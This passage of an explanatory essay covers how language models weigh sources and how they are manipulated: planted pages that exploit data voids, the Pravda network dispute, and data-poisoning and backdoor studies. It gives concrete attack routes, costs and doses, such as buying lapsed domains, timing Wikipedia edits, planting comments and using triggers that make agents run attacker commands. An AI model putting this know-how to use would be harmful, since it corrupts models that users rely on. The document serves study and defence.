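A model can't recall a website's reputation if the site never appeared in its training data, but researchers can state the source's reliability in the prompt.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to four-option questions from MMLU, replacing the dog with a professor or a friend in other versions. The researchers chose the suggested option regardless of whether it was right, and ran each question hundreds of times with and without the hint.

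One study tested three small models: Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. A hint from a professor had the most influence, but hints from a friend and a dog had nearly as much. In Qwen and Gemma, the dog's hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by at least seven on average. A sevenfold increase in odds raises an answer's probability from 25% to 70%.

The dog's opinion might just be the owner's guess, told as a joke. Guo and colleagues therefore also described a source with an exact accuracy. Suppose it names the right option with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If option X is right, the source names it with probability *r*. If X is wrong, the source names it with probability (1 − *r*)/3. A hint for X should therefore change the odds as follows:

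$$\text{odds after the hint} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At *r* = 0.25 the multiplier is 1, because the source is only guessing. At *r* = 0 the hint rules X out completely.

Qwen and Gemma moved towards X in both cases. The stated accuracy affected how far they moved, but far too little. Raising it from 5% to 95% should make the multiplier 361 times larger, but the multiplier became only about 4.3 times larger in Qwen and about 1.5 times larger in Gemma.

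Both models moved away from X when a professor said that the answer was *not* X. They could use negative evidence when it was stated in words, but did not infer it from a low percentage. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" multiplied the odds of X by about 1.55 on average, though the effect varied widely between questions. Warnings not to trust a quoted passage reduced the passage's influence but did not eliminate it.

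Fine-tuning could produce this habit if it rewards agreement with a suggestion. Guo and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and a useless one. It learned to follow both, though it still followed the informative source more. This shows that such rewards can create the habit, but Qwen and Gemma may have acquired it in some other way. Models with 2 to 4 billion parameters are a poor guide to the largest ones. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers in Learn2Discern, which suggests it is harder to sway, at least on questions it can already answer.

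Larger models can use a track record well when the prompt contains one. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, invented a village where two people forecast a river's level for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. Guan gave the model the full log and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely various claims were, given which forecaster endorsed them.

For a new river forecast, all six models gave more weight to the better forecaster. If both outcomes are equally likely at the start, the odds formula gives a difference of about 40 percentage points (90% against 50%).

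| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

*Extra points for a claim when the better forecaster endorses it, compared with the worse one.*

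The last two columns concern hidden causes of village events. A recurring fever, for example, might come from conditions in the goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the models gave weight to the forecaster's record on the river when judging claims about natural causes, but hardly any when judging claims about spiritual ones. Nobody has established how much weight is right. Skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of skill at explaining fevers, so these models may have trusted the forecaster too much on natural causes.

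The spiritual claims also started close to zero, which left little for an endorsement to add. When the models answered as residents of a village where people believe in spirits, these claims started between 26 and 63 points. The better forecaster's advantage on spiritual claims was still only 5 to 9 points for the two Claude models and GPT-5, compared with 25 or 26 on natural causes. For Qwen, the difference between the two kinds of claim disappeared, so a low starting point probably explains its earlier result.

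How a source explained its method also affected the models' judgments. When the better forecaster credited its forecasts to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, every model gave the same record less weight on questions about natural causes. The better forecaster then influenced GPT-5 slightly less than the worse one did.

Guan also repeated two experiments that other researchers had done with people. People found obscure New Age statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual guru, but most of the models rated them more credible from the guru. Most switched to the scientist when Guan rewrote the statements in physics vocabulary. In the other experiment, a trusted expert called the workings behind a belief "a mystery". People's confidence in religious beliefs fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, but it fell by at most 0.25 when models played those same people.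 Guan used only two statements of each kind and eight pairs of causes, so other materials might give different results.

### When only one page has the answer

A *data void* is a question that few reliable pages address, so a few unreliable ones dominate. Search engines had this problem before chatbots did. Data voids resemble the task on which models did worst in *The SMeL Test*, where a single unreliable document contains the answer and the model should decline to give it.

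Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, showed how easily someone can exploit a void. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* reports that he had heard that changing what chatbots tell people could be as easy as publishing a blog post. He wrote an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website, which gets little traffic, and cited the results of a South Dakota contest he had invented. This took him 20 minutes, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were repeating the article's claims, though Anthropic's Claude did not.

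Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's graph of search interest in the topic was a flat line. Germain therefore had no competing pages to outrank. A careful reader would still have had reason to doubt him, because people may call themselves champions on their own websites whether or not it is true. His page should therefore hardly change the reader's estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

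Data voids may be more common than the hot-dog example suggests. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* cites Google's statement that about 15% of searches in 2025 had never been made before. People also tend to ask chatbots longer and more specific questions, which fewer pages answer. BGR describes a growing business of planting blog posts to influence chatbots. Its examples include hair transplant clinics and companies selling gold as a retirement investment.

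The article also mentions reports that fraudsters had got false contact details for companies into Google's AI summaries. Anyone who calls a false number reaches the fraudster, and nothing in the answer looks unusual. The company's real number may be on its own website, so this may not be a true data void. The system could have avoided the error by giving the company's own page priority for contact details.

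Google told the BBC that its AI Overviews were 99% free of spam. Even if this is right, the figure covers all searches together. A spammer, like the adversary in Kearns and Li's proof, can choose what to target, so spam could be more common on the chosen topic.

On 15 May 2026, Google changed its spam policies to say they also apply to AI-generated answers in its search engine. PPC Land (2026) notes that the update added no new rules, and eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google said it was only clarifying rules it already enforced. Google finds violations with automated systems and some human reviewers, and the penalty, according to Gizmodo, is a lower ranking or removal from the results. This can stop a known spammer's page from reaching the model. It doesn't help with a page that was written in good faith but is wrong, and it doesn't make the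 model more likely to report that it found no good source.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Germain's page affected answers within a day, and Futurism describes the trick as exploiting live web search. The cause of a change in answers is harder to establish for a well-funded campaign that has run for years.

The Pravda network, which is separate from the Russian newspaper of that name, is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, suggested that they might instead be meant for the programs that collect text for language models, a tactic it called *LLM grooming*.

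In March 2025 NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, reported that ten chatbots had repeated false stories spread by the network in 33% of their answers. It had asked the chatbots about 15 of these stories, using neutral questions, questions that assumed the story was true, and requests written as if by a propagandist who wanted help. NewsGuard concluded that the network had succeeded in influencing Western AI systems.

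Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In their own audit of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed. Most of the references were on topics that reputable outlets had barely covered. They argued that these gaps in coverage, called data voids, explained the references better than a successful campaign to manipulate the models.

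The two percentages don't directly contradict each other, because the audits used different stories, prompts and chatbots. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users see such claims, since both teams chose questions on which the network had been active. Data voids can also be part of deliberate manipulation, since a campaign may create one by inventing a story that nobody else has written about, then fill it with its own pages.

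The audits measured what chatbots wrote, whereas the claim about grooming concerns how training data shaped the models. Several comparisons could separate an effect of training from one of retrieval:

| Comparison | If retrieval is the cause | If training is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off web search and ask again | The false story disappears | The false story remains |
| Keep search on, but block the network's sites and copies of their pages | The false story disappears | The false story remains |
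| Ask about a story first published after the model's training data ends | The model may repeat it | The model cannot have learned it |
| Train a second model without the network's pages, then test both with search off | The models give similar answers | The second model repeats the false stories less often |

A link to a Pravda page is good evidence that the search program found the page, but a missing link does not show that the story came from training, because the system may have read a page without citing it. The model may also have made up the falsehood in response to a leading prompt.

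If a model still repeats a false story with search off, it probably learned the story in training, but not necessarily from Pravda pages. The Pravda network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and social media channels, so the model could have learned the story from the originals, or even from articles that debunk it. Outsiders could look for details that occur only on the network's own pages, such as a distinctive mistranslation. The last comparison in the table tests the network's contribution more directly, but it requires the training data and the money to train two models.

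Thousands of pages in the training data might also make a site's name familiar to a model, which might then give the site's claims more weight when a search retrieves them. A test with search turned off would miss this effect. To detect it, researchers would have to give both models in the last comparison the same retrieved Pravda page and measure how much it changed each model's answer, as Learn2Discern does for other news sites.

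## How do hostile outsiders get into training data, and how much do they need?

The dispute over the Pravda network was partly about whether its pages had changed any model in training. Security researchers use the term *data poisoning* for attempts to change what a model learns by placing material in its training set. An attempt works only if a developer's collection program picks up the material and enough of it survives filtering and later training to affect the model.

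### Pages, comments and lapsed web addresses

Anyone can publish a web page, and developers collect most pretraining text without knowing who wrote it. Earlier research on poisoning assumed that attackers had access to the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider with little money could gain that access.

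One way is to take over web addresses that developers already use. The makers of several large image collections publish only a list of addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain, somebody else can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Researchers calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of a collection of 400 million pictures, or about 40,000 pictures. Far fewer can do damage. When the researchers altered 1,000 pictures in their own copy and trained an image-recognition model on it, the model mislabeled a chosen picture 60% of the time.

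Attackers can also exploit openly editable sites by timing their edits. Volunteers undo most vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but developers train on copies that Wikipedia makes at regular intervals, and a false edit that is live when a copy is made stays in that copy for good. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, although blocked accounts and limits on editing would lower the figure in practice. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. Waiting before finalising a copy would help a great deal, since volunteers undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

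The team did not edit any articles or serve any false pictures. It searched two image collections for domains that had changed hands and begun to serve different pictures, and found no sign of a real attack. Wikipedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness. Six of the image collections have since added digital fingerprints that reveal altered files, but three similar collections released later did not have them.

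More recently, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) looked beyond Wikipedia to the rest of the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examines comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they don't own. The researchers sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text in open training sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with their own text and ran the result through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training collection. About 72% of the planted comments remained after conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt to plant text on a randomly chosen page would get it into the training data.

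That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The true chance may be lower, because the team posted nothing on live sites, many of which block automated comments. Attackers can't use advertisements, because the text that the collection programs save doesn't include them.

### Users as a source

A chatbot's users are a source too, because developers may train on their conversations and on the ratings they give to answers.

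Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, is often cited as a warning. Microsoft said that it had built Tay from anonymised public data and material by its own writers, including improvisational comedians, and that Tay would get smarter as people chatted with it. Users fed it racist and antisemitic remarks, Tay began to post such remarks itself, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and said that a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness the company had overlooked.

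Many of Tay's worst posts were sentences that users had told it to repeat. Repeating a sentence on command is a different fault from learning something false, so Tay is a weaker example of poisoned training than it is reputed to be.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after a few days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. No attacker was involved. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. People often like answers that agree with them, so a thumbs-up is much better evidence that a user was pleased than that the answer was true.

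Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one user could exploit ratings. Users can't write a model's answers, but they can word a request so that the model sometimes states a falsehood, and then rate the false answers highly. If the developer trains on those ratings, the resulting change in the model affects everyone who uses it.

The researchers simulated this with an invented animal, the wag. They mixed 200 malicious examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. Given a claim that wags exist and a claim that they don't, the model chose the first 5% of the time before this training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the requests. Guessing would give 50%, so with the less effective wording the model showed almost no preference for either claim.

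When the researchers asked what a wag was, the model usually gave its old answer. The team had to use 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000 before false statements appeared in 16% of open-ended answers. Getting the model to write insecure code was much easier. With the original 200 examples, it did so in 60% of open-ended tasks, perhaps because it could already write such code and only had to be made more likely to do so. The team couldn't test any protections that commercial companies apply to their users' ratings.

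### From a share to a number

Researchers long measured poisoning as a share of the training data. Kearns and Li stated their limit on malicious examples as a share, and earlier work on language models often poisoned 0.1% of the data. When the dataset's size is fixed, the share and the number of bad examples rise together, so researchers can't tell from an experiment which one matters.

This made large models look safer, because developers train them on more text. Researchers count text in *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads. A model with 13 billion parameters might learn from 260 billion tokens. Few attackers could place 0.1% of that, which is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

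Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attackers need that many. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The model was meant to produce gibberish when a particular phrase appeared and to write normally otherwise.

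The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total. It then gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of what the model wrote next, a score that rises as the words become less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

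One hundred documents were not enough for any model, but 250 worked at every size, with rises of more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's, more than 20 times the share, when it was trained on the usual amount of text for its size. The smallest model was still the least affected, according to the chart Anthropic published with the results.

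Other experiments showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Hillel and colleagues found a similar result with ratings, where 100 malicious examples about financial news still had a strong effect among 10,000 ordinary ones.

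The main experiment tested only gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant and does little harm. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading commercial models. The team didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that attackers have found it harder to plant more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

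### Why honest text may not dilute the poison

The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows, which makes the common defense of web data, that most of it is honest, much less reassuring. Adding honest text would dilute the poison if its effect depended on its share of the data. With a near-constant number, the attacker's task stays about the same size while the number of places to put poison grows.

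Souly and colleagues suggest that large models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. Another, simpler reason is probably that honest text can correct a false lesson only if it deals with the same thing. If a trigger phrase appears in 250 documents and all of them are poisoned, the model learns what follows the phrase from those documents alone, and another 100 billion tokens without the phrase provide no evidence against them. Hillel and colleagues explain their result similarly, arguing that ordinary ratings mostly push a model in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the malicious ones.

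This reasoning also suggests that honest text should still help where it contradicts the false claim. Thousands of pages give the correct height of Mount Everest, so 250 pages with a false height might have little effect. A false claim about a rare drug interaction might be contradicted by only ten pages. The experiments with trigger phrases can't show how many documents an attacker would need in either case.

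Medical falsehoods are a harder test because plenty of honest text exists on the same subjects. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of a training set's tokens with false medical claims. Despite the honest text, models trained on the result were more likely to produce harmful medical statements, though they did as well as clean models on the usual medical tests. The study measured poison as a share of the training data, so it doesn't show whether a larger training set would need more false articles. The team's proposed defence compares a model's answers with a database of medical relationships and caught about 92% of the harmful ones.

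Poisoning one medical model could also affect models built on it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that clinical researchers often build on models that others have trained and shared.

### What filters and later training remove

The usual reply is that filtering, deduplication and later training remove much of the poison, and filters do make the attacker's job bigger. At Graf and colleagues' estimated success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. They think automated posting could manage this. But their comparison with Souly and colleagues' 250-document study may make the job look too easy, because the planted comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents in that study averaged 1,680 tokens. Two hundred and fifty comments would contain perhaps a thirtieth as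 much text, and neither study shows that so little would be enough.

The filters also didn't detect the poison. They kept 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the same kind of page with its original comments, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. Such filters remove pages that look like poor training material, and a fluent false comment doesn't make a decent page look poor. Deduplication made no difference, probably because it compared whole pages, and different pages with the same planted comment are still different documents. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish and other odd-looking attacks, but about two thirds of the false claims survived.

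Anthropic argues that the attacker's main problem has always been getting a chosen page into a company's training data, rather than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee a place for one page could make that page longer. Anthropic also thinks that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can examine both the data and the trained model after the attacker has committed to a plan.

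Later training on clean data can weaken the effects of poisoning but may not remove them. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

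Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend, with the backdoor working more often in larger models. They studied agents, which are models that run commands on a user's computer, and planted a backdoor that makes an agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They poisoned only the pretraining data, and the models then went through three more stages of clean training, including practice at using a computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and an ordinary piece of text as the trigger, the backdoor worked on 13.1% of test prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. A prompt counted if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they scored as well as clean models on tests of general ability.

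A preference between two companies can appear in any conversation, so fine-tuning on ordinary conversations might change it, whereas a backdoor stays inactive in clean training because its trigger never appears. This difference may explain why the two studies had different results about size, though neither tested that explanation.

Converting the doses into tokens makes the studies easier to compare.

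| Study and aim | Largest model (parameters) | Poisoned tokens | Result in that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues: gibberish after a trigger | 13 billion | 420,000 | Worked; effect of later training not tested |
| Graf and colleagues: preference for one company | 1.3 billion | about 520,000 | Up 11.2 points before fine-tuning, 2.3 points after |
| Hu and colleagues: run a command, rare trigger | 4 billion | about 500,000 | 1.4% of prompts after later training |
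| Hu and colleagues: run a command, rare trigger | 4 billion | about 100 million | 10.5% of prompts after later training |
| Hu and colleagues: run a command, ordinary trigger | 4 billion | about 100 million | 92.7% of prompts after later training |

The three teams used roughly the same amount of poison, but Souly and colleagues got a reliable effect, while the other two were left with a weak one after later training. The 1.4% figure is rough because it comes from a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, and a run with twenty times as many gave 0.8%. Because Hu and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens for every model, their results can't show whether a complex backdoor needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share, though they do show that 250 documents is not a universal threshold.

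If a few hundred or a few thousand documents can matter, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues therefore see more promise in controlling what an agent can do, for example by limiting its permissions or asking a person to approve risky commands. Those controls don't stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice. Graf and colleagues propose changes closer to the source. Developers could strip out comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page, and site owners could require people to log in before posting.

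### The poisoning campaigns of 2026

Some people now try to poison models openly, as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes their hope that unreliable models will discourage companies from collecting creative work without permission. Some want to flood the web with misleading text, while artists use tools such as Nightshade, which makes pictures harder for a model to learn from through changes that people barely notice. According to the article, though, AI companies clean their data, and smaller systems in hospitals or banks, which have fewer checks, might suffer more than ChatGPT. It gives no measurements of either effect.

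AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning started in January and had gained 46,000 followers by August. Its best-known success was a set of posts claiming that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, after a bite from his vice president. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim as fact.

That summary is weak evidence of poisoned training. The supposed death was very recent, so the system probably retrieved the posts, as other chatbots had retrieved Thomas Germain's hot-dog article. Neither TechRadar nor AdNews gives evidence that the campaigns have changed a trained commercial model.

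Making a model worse at everything is also a different task from planting a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with different shares of random corruption and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The damage Δ roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where ε is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If *a* is 1, cutting the share to a hundredth cuts the damage to a hundredth. If *a* is ½, it cuts the damage only to a tenth. Either way, the damage shrinks as honest text accumulates around a fixed amount of poison. Halder and colleagues didn't compare share with number directly, and they used larger shares than the backdoor studies, so applying the formula to a small campaign is a stretch.

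By a rough calculation, making a model worse overall probably takes far more poison than planting a backdoor. If all 46,000 followers wrote ten posts of 100 tokens each, and a developer kept every one, they would add 46 million tokens. That is less than 0.0005% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, which is probably too little to make the model noticeably worse overall. It is also about 110 times as much poison as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor.

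To use it that way, the followers would have to agree on one thing to teach and keep repeating it. If everyone invents a different joke, the errors are scattered, and in Krestnikov's experiments scattered errors did much less damage than coherent ones. The rabies story was coordinated, but in training it would compete with all the later news coverage of a living president.

Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content is clearly satire. Developers can exclude the group by name from their training data, but its members' posts elsewhere on Reddit would be much harder to find.

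## What is gained and lost by training only on vetted sources?

A developer worried about planted or merely bad pages could train only on sources that someone has approved. The opposite policy is to take in nearly everything and hope that good text outweighs bad. Most developers do something in between, downloading a large part of the web and discarding most of it. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) began with 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Removing duplicates and pages that failed simple checks left 200 billion, from which they selected 29 billion to train each model.

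### From a crawl to a training set

Developers first decide which web addresses to skip. Several open collections have used a list of mostly adult sites maintained by a university in Toulouse, so the list's maintainers help decide what models are trained on. Site owners also make part of this decision by blocking AI companies' web crawlers. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) points to a sharp rise in mid-2023 in the number of websites that do so.

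Next, the developers remove duplicates. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as copies if they shared more than 90% of their twenty-word sequences. This method misses paraphrased copies, so if two newspapers each rewrite the same press release, both articles stay in the dataset.

A quality filter then scores the remaining pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. They trained a simple classifier to use words and phrases to distinguish 240 million words of reference text from 240 million words of random web text. A page scores well if it resembles the reference texts, which came in equal parts from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes.

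Whoever picks the reference texts picks a trusted core. For GPT-3, that core depended partly on the votes of Reddit users, most of whom were young men. For two newer filters, the developers left much of the judgement to another model. The FineWeb-Edu filter imitates the ratings that Meta's Llama 3 gave web pages for educational value, and the DCLM filter selects pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

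TrustRank extends trust through links, which a spammer has to get from other people. A quality filter accepts text that resembles vetted sources. Because writers control the style of their own pages, a false article written like an encyclopedia entry can pass the filter without anyone's endorsement.

After filtering, the developers decided how much of each source to use. Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate small model on each of their larger sources, then gave more weight to sources whose models did well on standard tests. They assumed the small sources were good. Patents were by far the largest source, but they trained the final model on only a quarter of them, while they used one collection of scientific papers six times. A sentence in one of those papers therefore had about 24 times the weight of a sentence in a patent.

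Many developers save their best material for the end of training, when the adjustments to the model get smaller. For this stage, Kandpal and colleagues kept about half of their sources, including Wikipedia, textbooks and question-and-answer sites, and left out patents, court decisions and old books.

### Licences, style and truth

None of these steps checks whether a page is true. Even thorough vetting can omit this check, as it did for the Common Pile, a dataset of 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources. All of the text is either out of copyright or under a licence that lets anyone reuse it for any purpose. People often repost others' work under a false licence, so Kandpal and colleagues dropped any source unless they were confident that the copyright holder had chosen the licence. They checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand and picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels to transcribe.

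The news sites that passed include Alt News and Factly, two Indian fact-checking organisations, and Tasnim, an Iranian news agency with close ties to the Revolutionary Guards. Reuters isn't on the list because it reserves its rights. Books published before 1929 passed because their copyright has expired in the United States, but their medical advice predates antibiotics. News makes up about 0.04% of the training text and the main collection of pre-1929 books 1.2%, so these sources may do little harm.

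Writing style is also a poor guide to whether a text is true. Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on about 9,900 articles from news sites that a media-rating website considers factually reliable and 7,700 from sites it considers unreliable. The two groups scored in almost the same range. The filter also gave prize-winning poems and plays lower scores than fan fiction.

That was a copy of a 2020 filter, and newer ones might do better. But Wettig and colleagues found that much of the effect of FineWeb-Edu's filter comes from the subjects it selects. In their experiments, models with a billion parameters averaged 51.6% on nine tests of knowledge and common sense when trained on a random sample of the cleaned web, and 54.2% when trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection. The team then copied only the filter's proportions, taking the same share of each topic and type of page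 but choosing the pages at random. The average was 53.8%, which preserved 84% of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on more science and history, and little came from choosing better pages within those subjects. The DCLM filter reached 55.1%, but its proportions alone accounted for only 35% of its gain, so it must also be selecting pages on some other basis.

### What a restricted collection costs in test scores

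Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, on the Common Pile. They compared these models with others of the same size trained on the same amount of unrestricted text.

| Model | Tokens read | Average of all eleven tests | Average of the nine tests without coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 59.7 |
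| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Across all eleven tests, training on the restricted collection does not appear to reduce performance. But much of Comma's strength is in coding, and programmers publish a great deal of code under open licences. Without the two coding tests, Comma scores about one point below these rivals at 1 trillion tokens and about a point and a half below Llama 2 and DeepSeek at 2 trillion.

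The rival models also differed from Comma in their training methods, so a smaller experiment compares the text itself more fairly. The team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The model trained on Comma's data averaged 40.8%, about the same as the one trained on OSCAR, a lightly filtered web collection (40.9%), and better than those trained on three earlier openly licensed collections (36.2% to 37.6%). The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web collection, averaged 43.7%.

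Comma's data matched FineWeb on school science and academic questions. It did much worse on HellaSwag (39.9% against 48.2%), a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a description of everyday life. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the most helpful material for this test is personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport, of which the Common Pile has few. The missing pages were left out because their writers had never put an open licence on them, not because anyone had judged them unreliable.

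Quantity is the more serious limit. After filtering, the Common Pile has about 460 billion tokens. To train on as many tokens as Qwen3 did, a model would have to go through it nearly eighty times, and repetition helps less each time. Even the version of Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens went through some sources up to sixteen times. The supply is growing, though, as about half of the material dates from 2020 or later.

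### Whose writing a filter keeps

Filters trained on reference texts also favour some writers over others. Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and scored them with their copy of the GPT-3 filter. Articles from a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale than those from a similar school in an entirely urban one. Scores were about 1 point higher where local homes were worth twice as much, and also about 1 point higher where the school had four times as many students.

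These effects are modest and, together with the schools' other features, explain only 14% of the variation. Subject mattered more, with opinion pieces about the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered a score by 5 points. A careful first-hand account of a flood in a small town would lose points for being local and first-hand, although both make the writer a better witness.

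Wikipedia and the press, which supply much of the reference text, have their own gaps. Gururangan and colleagues report that seven of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia are American presidents. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, and the top sources are British and American news organisations.

Languages other than English can disappear altogether. Kandpal and colleagues removed text that a classifier did not recognise as English. Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection about the same size as theirs, covers more languages and so has much less English. A resemblance filter also needs reference texts in every language it handles, and these are scarce for a language with a small Wikipedia and few digitised books.

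### When the approved sources are wrong

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization said on Twitter that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" and spread mainly through droplets. Many national health authorities gave similar advice. In July, 239 scientists argued in an open letter that the virus also spread through the air, but the WHO did not clearly accept this in its public guidance until 2021.

For a year, a collection limited to health authorities would have contained this error and almost nothing that contradicted it. Adding more authorities would not have helped, because many of them followed the WHO. A collection that also included medical journals would have had the scientists' letter, which *Clinical Infectious Diseases* published. A vetted list therefore protects better against shared errors if it includes institutions that reach their conclusions independently.

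After a source corrects an error, the model may still repeat it until the developer trains the model again. Even then, the old pages may still outnumber the corrected ones in the new training data. In 2020, unvetted sources would have given the model more dissenting views, some from aerosol scientists and many from people who were wrong about nearly everything else. Without a way to tell these groups apart, the extra pages might not have improved the model's answers.

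### Bad examples can be useful

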